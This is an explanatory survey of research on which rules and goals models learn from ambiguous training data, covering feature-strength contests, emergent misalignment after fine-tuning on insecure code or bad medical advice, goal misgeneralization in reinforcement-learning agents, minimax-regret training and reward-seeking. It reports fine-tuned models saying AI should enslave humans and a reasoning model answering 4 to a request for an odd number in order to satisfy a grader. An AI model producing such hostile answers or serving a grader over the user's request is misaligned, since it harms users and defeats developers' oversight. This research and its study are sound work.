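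Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when training used rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 continued film reviews and earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained a target feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, which usually appeared with the word "review", a spurious feature. The model earned high reward on prompts that broke this link only once they made up 5 per cent of its training prompts. With a harder target feature, based on counting spaces, they had to make up 50 per cent.

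No training prompt contained the target feature alone. On prompts that did, most of the models that had stopped following the spurious feature still did not reliably follow the target one. Cruz and colleagues suggest that some models had learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt as separate cases. The researchers also discarded runs that failed on ordinary prompts, and each task had only one spurious feature.

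A more recent study, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), supports the general idea. It tested how well models learn new relations built on facts they already know, using a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Models generalized better when the probe could read the known answers before fine-tuning. How well a model could recall the facts was a weaker predictor. The fine-tuned models' errors also resembled the probe's, which suggests that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe detects.

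### A strength score for every feature

Extractability has to be measured for each model and feature, and it does not predict how strongly one feature will beat another. The experiment with Spanish code and English prose, whose 2 by 2 design the first section described, led to a more precise measure. The classifier followed language in that experiment. Its author then repeated the contest with 37 features, including writing in capitals, using metaphors, giving medical information and lying. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could each be turned into four suitable sets of texts. Training on each diagonal of the grid gave two contests per pair, or 1,326 in total.

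Most of the contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In one version, the author fine-tuned the whole model to label the texts. In another, the model's weights stayed unchanged, and a linear probe learned the labels from the model's *activations*, the numbers its units produce, averaged over the text.

The result of a contest is a number d(A, B), the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A over B on the two untrained combinations. The study gives each feature a *feature strength* s, chosen so that

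d(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. A difference of 5 corresponds to odds of e⁵, or about 150 to one.

To test the scores, the author recalculated them with one pair left out and predicted that pair's result, then repeated this for every pair.

| | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly in left-out pairs | 92.4% | 96.5% |
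| Variation in d explained in left-out pairs | 74% | 85% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation of strengths with four other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

This is some of the best evidence that rule choice can be predictable. One score per feature was enough to predict the winner of most contests, and simpler explanations did poorly. Predictions based on text length, for example, were right only 53 per cent of the time. Both features in a left-out pair had already been in many other contests, so the test shows that scores carry over to new pairings. A new feature would need contests of its own before it had a score.

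For probes, there is a way around this. Let a be the change in average activations when feature A switches from its second value to its first, and b the same for B. The two training classes differ by a + b, so a simple probe measures activations along that direction. A test text that has A's first value and B's second lies (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

½(a − b)·(a + b) = ½(|a|² − |b|²).

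The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more. The size of that change measures how widely a feature registers in the model's representation, not the length of the program needed to detect it. Fine-tuning fits this pattern less well. Short planted cues, such as a random string, influenced it much more than their effect on average activations would suggest.

Language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This matters for anyone training a classifier to detect lies if all the lies in the training data share a tone or format. In one contest, a model fine-tuned on emotional lies and unemotional truths learned to classify texts by emotion. It then put an unemotional text in the same class as the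 truths even though every sentence in it was false. Making lies more blatant rarely reversed a clear result. The safety-related features were stronger in fine-tuning with a 27-billion-parameter model, though only the harmfulness feature was much stronger.

### Naming the feature, and other ways to change the winner

Telling a model which feature matters can change what it learns from the same examples. In the feature-strength study, naming a feature in the instruction (for instance, asking the model to classify texts by how many figures they contained) usually made the fine-tuned model more likely to use that feature, even when it would otherwise have lost to another. In the larger model, this worked even for lying. Naming a feature hardly affected the probes, and it made fine-tuned models less likely to use some features that were already very strong.

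Conditional complexity may explain why naming a feature helps. When the instruction names the feature, the rule "follow the instruction" is short, but without the instruction, training has to single out that feature from everything else the model represents. The probe averages activations over the text itself, and the instruction barely changed those activations.

Counterexamples also helped, and their number mattered more than their proportion. In another test, the author added a whole third cell of the grid to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, so the stronger feature no longer fitted the data. The classifiers followed the intended feature in the fourth cell in 69 per cent of cases, but failed systematically when the difference in strength was above about 12.7. Many of those failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours.

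One score per feature cannot explain every result. When the model was fine-tuned to distinguish confident happy texts from hedged sad ones, it learned to use mood. When it was fine-tuned to distinguish confident sad texts from hedged happy ones, it used confidence instead. Sycophancy and hedging showed a similar reversal. These reversals usually involved features with related representations, but the author could not determine what causes them. They almost never occurred with probes. The formula predicts this because switching to the other diagonal exchanges a + b and a − b, which leaves their product unchanged.

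Results were also unreliable when two features had similar strengths. In these cases, about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every text the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on more.

The author designed the study's experiments and wrote the report, but an automated AI system did most of the work and sometimes misunderstood its instructions. The author checked the designs, read some of the generated texts and confirmed that the code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80 per cent confident in the overall account. The large number of contests makes a chance result unlikely, but it does not rule out a fault in how the AI models wrote and labelled the texts.

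### Accidental cues in real training data

Developers rarely build such correlations on purpose, but ordinary training data contains them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied *post-training*, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from many collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, but the examples in a collection can share other features too.

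Tülu 3, an assistant whose training data is public, sometimes answered a formally worded question with code, although the question had nothing to do with programming. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in a single collection of coding tasks. Those examples fit both the rule "write code when the task calls for it" and the rule "write code when the wording is formal".

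In another case, about 250 training examples taught a model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the suggestion in a question that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then also rejected true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues tested the cause by training models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims. These models rejected true claims less often, but still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false ones.

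Similar failures occur in leading commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model could evidently do the sum, so something in the form of the question apparently triggered a correction. Murray and colleagues found such cases with a program that searches for failures, so the program's success rate doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use. But the failures were not one-offs, because in most of the experiments reworded versions of the same prompts still failed tens of per cent of the time.

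### From a narrow task to a general trait

The rules in these examples concern when to use a behaviour, but fine-tuning data can also leave open what kind of assistant would behave that way. If every example shows an assistant giving bad medical advice, the data fit both "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful". Questions on other subjects can show which rule the model learned.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1 gave such answers about 50 per cent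 of the time. They call this broad change *emergent misalignment*.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The assistant's insecure answers were the same in the second control, but the request gave an innocent reason for them. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. They also found the effect in a model without post-training, so it doesn't depend on the model first learning to be a harmless assistant.

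The general trait was still partly tied to its training context, so the fine-tuned models fell somewhere between "do this here" and "be this kind of system". The models gave more misaligned answers when the experimenters asked for answers in the form of code. Models fine-tuned on number sequences with sinister associations were most misaligned when the questions were laid out like the training examples.

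Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are diffuse and don't serve any consistent goal. They review several studies that link the effect to features already in the model. One found that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. If a single feature produces many sorts of harmful answer, strengthening it may be easier than learning one new exception.

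### Why the general solution wins

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in the forum post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, tested whether general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. To train a narrow version, they added a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects. This version gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model could therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce it.

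They compared the two solutions in three ways, using several sizes of adjustment to the model:

- The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data, with a smaller total change to the weights.
- When they added random noise to the changes, the general solution's loss rose more slowly.
- When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

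The first two results can be read as measurements of description length. If we assume in advance that small changes to the weights are more likely than large ones, a smaller change takes fewer bits to encode. A change that tolerates noise can also be stored with fewer digits. This tolerance suggests that the general solution occupies more of weight space, so the volume explanation of simplicity bias would also predict a bias towards it.

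But the general solution also fitted the training data better, so simplicity may not be the only reason the model learned it. A reader's comment on the post offers an explanation for the better fit. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to recognise them, and a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. If the model assigns only a 95 per cent probability to a question being medical, it may give the training answer as little as 95 per cent of the probability it otherwise would, which raises the loss by up to about 0.07 bits. Confidently classifying a medical question as non-medical would raise the loss much more. A model that gives bad advice on everything avoids this extra loss because it doesn't need to tell the questions apart.

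This explanation is plausible but untested, and a longer rule does not always have to hedge. A related result suggests that changing how training proceeds does not easily separate the better fit from the broad harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None gave better behaviour on other subjects with a similar or lower training loss.

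### Predicting which trait will spread

Training on narrow data can also cause broad generalization of traits that aren't harmful. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, cites a December 2025 paper by Betley and others, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as though it lived in that century. In hindsight this is easy to explain, because a speaker from that period would use those names.

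Terry tried to predict such a change. One copy of a model learned to name sports teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another learned to name teams from the South. Terry predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies changed their answers to several of nine political questions, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. The unmodified model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both copies sometimes answered 1.

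The two copies may only have learned to state opinions, or they may have become less coherent, since their explanations often contradicted their ratings. With one training run per region, the experiment is weak evidence about political traits. It does show that a plausible story about a model's associations can easily give the wrong prediction. Emergent misalignment itself was highly unexpected, according to a pre-publication survey of experts reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

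Researchers have since looked for simpler predictors, such as a model's size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on insecure code and on bad medical advice. Size correlated with misalignment at 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medicine. Models above 200 billion parameters were consistently affected, and those below 70 billion were not. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only half a billion parameters trained on different data, so there is no general size below which a model is safe. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that the measured rate of misalignment also changed substantially when the test prompts were longer.

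Developers can reduce the spread of an unwanted trait by instructing the model to show it during training and removing the instruction afterwards, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The instruction accounts for the behaviour, much as the request for insecure code did in Betley and colleagues' control, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which this method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent during realistic reinforcement learning.

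However, the trait remains, conditional on something like the instruction. Prompts that share the instruction's keywords, or even negate the instruction, can trigger it. Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with a temporary set of extra weights that supplies the trait. In their tests, the basic version of this method left far fewer accidental triggers, but it also tended to weaken the traits they wanted to keep. The averages over nine experiments were too uncertain to show how much better the method is overall.

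### Neighbouring checkpoints

All these predictions treat the pretrained model as fixed, but the same fine-tuning can affect *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during pretraining) differently, even when they were saved only a little apart. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*.

One prompt contained solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the subtraction answers 8. On tests of this kind, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The solved examples fit both rules at each checkpoint, but the rule the model usually followed changed twice.

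Wen and colleagues rule out some ordinary explanations for these swings. Scores on ten common benchmarks stayed stable over the same period, and a single further training step barely changed the answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. A checkpoint that did well on one data set often did badly on another of the same type, so the swings don't look like a switch between one generally simple way of working and another.

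Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer. They suspect that the representations that broad generalization depends on break down and recover during pretraining, but they have not shown this directly. Their results make it risky to predict how fine-tuning will affect one checkpoint from how it affected another.

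### The random seed of pretraining

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The models learned facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The data did not include coordinates, so the models had to form an internal map from these facts.

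Fine-tuning then taught the networks to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. A network could therefore succeed in training with either one map of the world or two unrelated maps, one for each group. To distinguish these possibilities, the test mixed cities from both groups.

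The pretraining losses of all 278 networks were within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed cities ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 15 networks reached 30 per cent. The median network scored 89 per cent on new examples like those in fine-tuning, and many that did well on those examples failed on the mixed cities. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

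To test for causation, Yang and Park altered the representations. In a separate version of the experiment, giving a network the true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on mixed cities from 17 to 90 per cent. Coordinates shuffled among the cities gave no improvement. They also trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal representations of a good one, which raised the poor networks' accuracy after fine-tuning to 27 and 28 per cent. Training a poor network to copy the good one's outputs left it at 7 per cent, even though the two networks then agreed on more of the pretraining text.

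This provides some of the causal evidence that the early work on extractability lacked. The formula for an angle has the same length for every starting seed, but networks differ in how much of the formula's input they already represent in a usable form, and so in how much they still have to learn during fine-tuning. Yang and Park obtained a similar improvement by transferring representations between differently seeded copies of Pythia, a family of small language models, but only when the representations came from the deeper layers.

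Of the 27 pretrained networks with the lowest losses, only 2 were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as a random choice would give. The 27 networks ranked highest by a linear probe of their internal maps, applied before any fine-tuning, included 7 of the 15.

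## Reinforcement-learning agents and the goals they pick up

A reinforcement-learning agent's rewards often fit several goals. If a game rewards an agent for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that has learned to go to the coin earns the same reward as one that has just learned to go right.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of what agents do when goals that matched in training call for different behaviour. It defines an agent trained on a reward R as misgeneralizing its goal if, in new conditions, the agent earns little of that reward but still acts capably, as though it were maximising some other reward R′. An agent that gets stuck against a wall in a new maze doesn't meet this definition, because it no longer acts capably. Nor does an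 agent that exploits a badly written reward, since it scores well while doing something its designers didn't want, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on a correct reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to achieve that goal. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which was a loss of competence. When they gave it a partner that used a wrong order, it followed that partner past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its negative rewards.

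Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to calculate whether an agent's behaviour is goal-directed. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that responds to each observation in a set way. In a small gridworld, some simulated paths led reliably to the place where the goal used to be. Their negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so they were much more probable under the goal explanation. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, so these were more probable under the device explanation. The calculation requires a prior over possible goals, which is hard to choose, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

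### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

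An agent can ignore the coin and still run into it often. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even their agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this calculation predicted, so they may not have ignored it completely.

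Agents went for the coin much more reliably when it lay in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and larger proportions helped further. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 counterexamples, whereas an ideal learner would need only one. In another game, a mouse looked for cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was scattered over a small region around the corner, agents still headed for the corner. The region had to be quite large before they relied on the cheese instead.

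"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also fit everything the CoinRun agents had done. To separate these two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked straight through every time, so its actions followed "go right". But their training method has two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no detectable effect on them. The actor and critic share most of their network, yet they had learned different substitutes for the coin, so such an agent may have no single goal.

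A third game rewards the agent for opening chests, and opening one uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key-collecting was easier to learn because agents succeed at it more often than at opening chests. If so, a goal can be easier to learn without having a shorter description.

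### Shields and trees

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent dies and uses up the shield. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes. Monsters are almost always around during episodes this short, so the rules "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" do about equally well.

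The test episodes lasted 200 steps, and the agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, but it did so less than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so it had learned something between the two goals. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

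The Tree Gridworld environment has no separate test phase. The agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent is still unskilled, any improvement in chopping increases its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" favour the same changes. Once it became skilled, the agent cleared the trees in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave the last six standing. In a version where trees could die out permanently, it drove them extinct. The agent's own progress, rather than a change made by an experimenter, produced the cases in which the two goals favour different behaviour.

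### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated where this preference comes from by training more than 1,000 agents.

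Shrinking the picture to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent receives made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So the researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred it to the gem.

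Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the image format explains the green-line result better than a preference for shape does. The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red grid alone or the green grid alone. In the green grid, a green line looks the same as a yellow one. On black backgrounds, the 100 agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green line, although many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. Something else must explain the rest, and a few agents may have learned the shape.

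"Follow the red grid" and "follow the green grid" are equally long rules, so a simplicity prior gives them equal weight. That fits the even split but doesn't let us predict what any particular agent will do. A person would naturally think of colour and shape as the candidate rules, but many of the agents were using a single colour channel, which the original test for telling the rules apart could not reveal.

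Only one of 512 agents trained to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. At that rate, ten training runs would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing such an agent.

### Fewest parameters or earliest learned

The coin, shield and tree examples all suggest that agents adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training. We can measure a goal's simplicity by counting the parameters needed to encode it. A goal that fixes fewer of a network's weights leaves more of them free to vary without changing the goal, so it occupies a region with more dimensions. In a network with three weights, a goal that fixes one weight occupies a plane, while a goal that fixes two occupies a line. According to the volume explanation of simplicity bias, training is then more likely to end up near the plane, which corresponds to the simpler goal.

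The hypothesis fits the examples reasonably well. Running to the end of a level doesn't require the agent to recognise coins, and always collecting shields doesn't require it to check for monsters. However, these judgments of simplicity were made after the experiments, by intuition rather than by counting any weights. The volume argument also assumes fixed training data, but the tree-chopping agent kept changing the data it learned from.

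Another possibility, in line with the speed explanation, is that the habit an agent learns fastest takes control of its behavior before other habits develop. The tree-chopping agent learned to chop everything before it learned to hold back, which fits this account and the fewest-parameters hypothesis equally well.

Changing the order of training could distinguish the two possibilities. If one agent is trained on task A and then task B, and another on B and then A, they should end up with clearly different goals only if early learning determines the goal.

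### Predicting goals from a training history

Brown and Young (2026) ran this comparison on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents searched 8 by 8 mazes for an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object earned them 1 point, and every other step lost them 0.1 points. Agents trained for one or two stages of 3 million steps each, and the second stage usually had a different goal. Of the 298 agents, 108 trained with only the goal object in the maze, and 190 had a second, worthless object present in at least some of the training.

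Brown and Young tested what the agents had learned to pursue by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one each agent reached first. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 objects, which made 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent with one another, though nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to feature strength in classifiers. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

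The scores showed how the agents' preferences depended on their training:

- Shape usually counted for more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, the least. But agents trained on a red diamond cared more about red.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.
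- A feature that appeared in both stages became stronger and held back the new one. After training on a red diamond, an agent trained on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that had only ever looked for a red cross.

The last effect resembles gradient starvation, in which, once a model can solve the task with one feature, training does little to teach it another. The effect also made the order of the stages matter, but only when the two goals shared a feature.

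### Latent policy gradients

To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a model called *latent policy gradients*, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes those numbers.

An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The value of the object to the agent is

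v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers that describes how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. In a maze with objects A and B, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1).

The 1 stands for reaching neither object. With only a goal object present, the middle term disappears.

The simulated training then raises w step by step in the direction that most increases

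J = P + τ·h(P),

where P is the probability of reaching the goal and h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is the uncertainty of the outcome. The second term stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If the only object is the goal, the direction of change is

(1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ,

which becomes zero when v = 1/τ. Simulated training therefore continues until the value of the goal reaches 1/τ. If there is a second stage, it starts from the w that the first stage produced.

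The last step is to choose S, τ and a starting value for w, which together contain 57 numbers. Brown and Young used the same numbers for every agent and adjusted them until the simulated preferences matched the real ones as closely as possible.

The condition φ · Sw = 1/τ defines a flat surface in the space of possible w's. Training on a goal moves w along a line at right angles to that surface until it reaches it, so each stage projects w onto a new surface:

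w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ.

Training thus makes the smallest change to w that gives the current goal its full value. It doesn't remove what earlier stages added in other directions, which is why old goals persist.

An example with two features, red and cross, shows how the order of training can matter. Suppose S multiplies red by 1 and cross by 2, with no interaction, w starts at (0, 0), and 1/τ is 5. For a red cross, φ is (1, 1) and Sᵀφ is (1, 2), whose squared length is 5. Training moves w to (5/5) × (1, 2) = (1, 2). Red then has a value of 1 and cross has a value of 2 × 2 = 4, so an agent choosing between a black cross and a red diamond would pick the cross about 20 times as often as the diamond.

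Now suppose that the agent first learns to find a red object whose shape plays no part. This moves w to (5, 0) and makes red worth 5. A red cross then already has its full value, so a second stage on red crosses changes nothing and the agent never learns to value crosses. If the stages come in the opposite order, crosses keep their value:

| Training | Final w | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
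| Red cross only | (1, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| Red object, then red cross | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red object | (5, 2) | 5 | 4 |

Psychologists call this effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that it later hears with the light. In Brown and Young's mazes the blocking was only partial, because the first object also had a shape, which gained some of the value that red gains here.

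### How much the order matters

Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler versions. The table gives the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better:

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores everything before the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
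| Guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that gives each object a score could get below 0.092 on the full data, even with separate scores for every agent. The full model closes 79 per cent of the gap between guessing and that limit, and the version without order closes 78 per cent. Knowing which goals an agent has trained on, including the early ones, therefore helps prediction a lot, but knowing their order adds little on average. Order mattered somewhat more when the model predicted two-stage agents from one-stage agents.

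This supports neither hypothesis in its simple form. Early goals have lasting effects, and their order sometimes changes the outcome, which counts against the idea that the final goal depends only on how many weights each goal leaves free. But if the first goal learned generally determined the final one, ignoring the order should have hurt the predictions much more than it did. The fitted model's predictions depend mostly on how strongly the network responds to each feature. Those strengths (8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black) came from the agents' choices, and counting parameters would not obviously have ranked the features the same way.

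The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and no agent had more than two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest the runs are worth repeating. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may fail for more complicated goals.

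The preference for shape here is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues seemed to find. The two sets of mazes had differently drawn objects, and the agents had different networks, so a feature that is easy to learn in one maze may not be easy in another. The strength of a preference in one environment is therefore a poor basis for predicting an agent's goals in another.

### Training on the cases that separate two goals

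Designers who can't predict which goal an agent will prefer can try to make the unintended one fail during training. Placing a few coins at random did this in CoinRun, but only because the experimenters already knew that the coin's position mattered. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a method that automatically looks for situations where the unintended goal fails.

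The method uses *regret*, the difference between the best score possible on a level θ and the score the agent's policy π gets there:

regret(π; θ) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected score. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. *Minimax regret* training instead minimises the largest regret that an opponent could cause by choosing the levels.

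Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for reaching some cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the maximum, it can stop with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this more generally. When scores lie between 0 and 1, and the levels that separate the two goals make up a share of the training data no larger than the tolerated shortfall ε, some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal counts as a success. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a policy, but whether it does depends on the learner's bias.

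The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on any solvable level where it misses the cheese, however rare those levels are, so an opponent that picks the levels will keep choosing them. The second theorem states that any policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum scores within ε of the best possible average on every mixture of the available levels. Since a policy can see which level it is in, some policy plays every level perfectly, which makes the minimum zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε on each level, and so on any average of them. This argument does not depend on which goal the learner finds simpler.

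Real training only approximates this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that store the levels with the highest estimated regret and train on those. One also randomly edits the stored levels. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. With the regret methods, 1 per cent or less was enough to prevent this. Ordinary training also needed about 10 per cent in a game with keys and chests, but only 1 per cent in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

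The more advanced method worked at every proportion tested, down to 1 in 100,000, when a program calculated the best possible score for each level. Usually no such program exists, so the method has to estimate the best score from the highest one the agent has achieved. In the game with keys and chests, agents so rarely did well on the levels that mattered that these estimates were unreliable, and the method did worse than ordinary training. It could also find separating levels only if training already contained some or its edits could create them.

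The guarantee also requires that the levels include cases that expose the unintended goal and that the reward in those cases is correct. Designers don't need to know beforehand what that goal is.

### When the rival goal is the reward itself

Some large language models may have learned a goal that no amount of training with rewards can reveal. During reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores the model's answers. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Searching for cases with high regret can't tell them apart, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward has no regret as measured by the grader's scores.

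*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had not had safety training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. A model may recognise such a prompt as a test and respond accordingly, so the researchers wanted a test that could distinguish following the user from seeking reward without putting the grader's preferences in the prompt.

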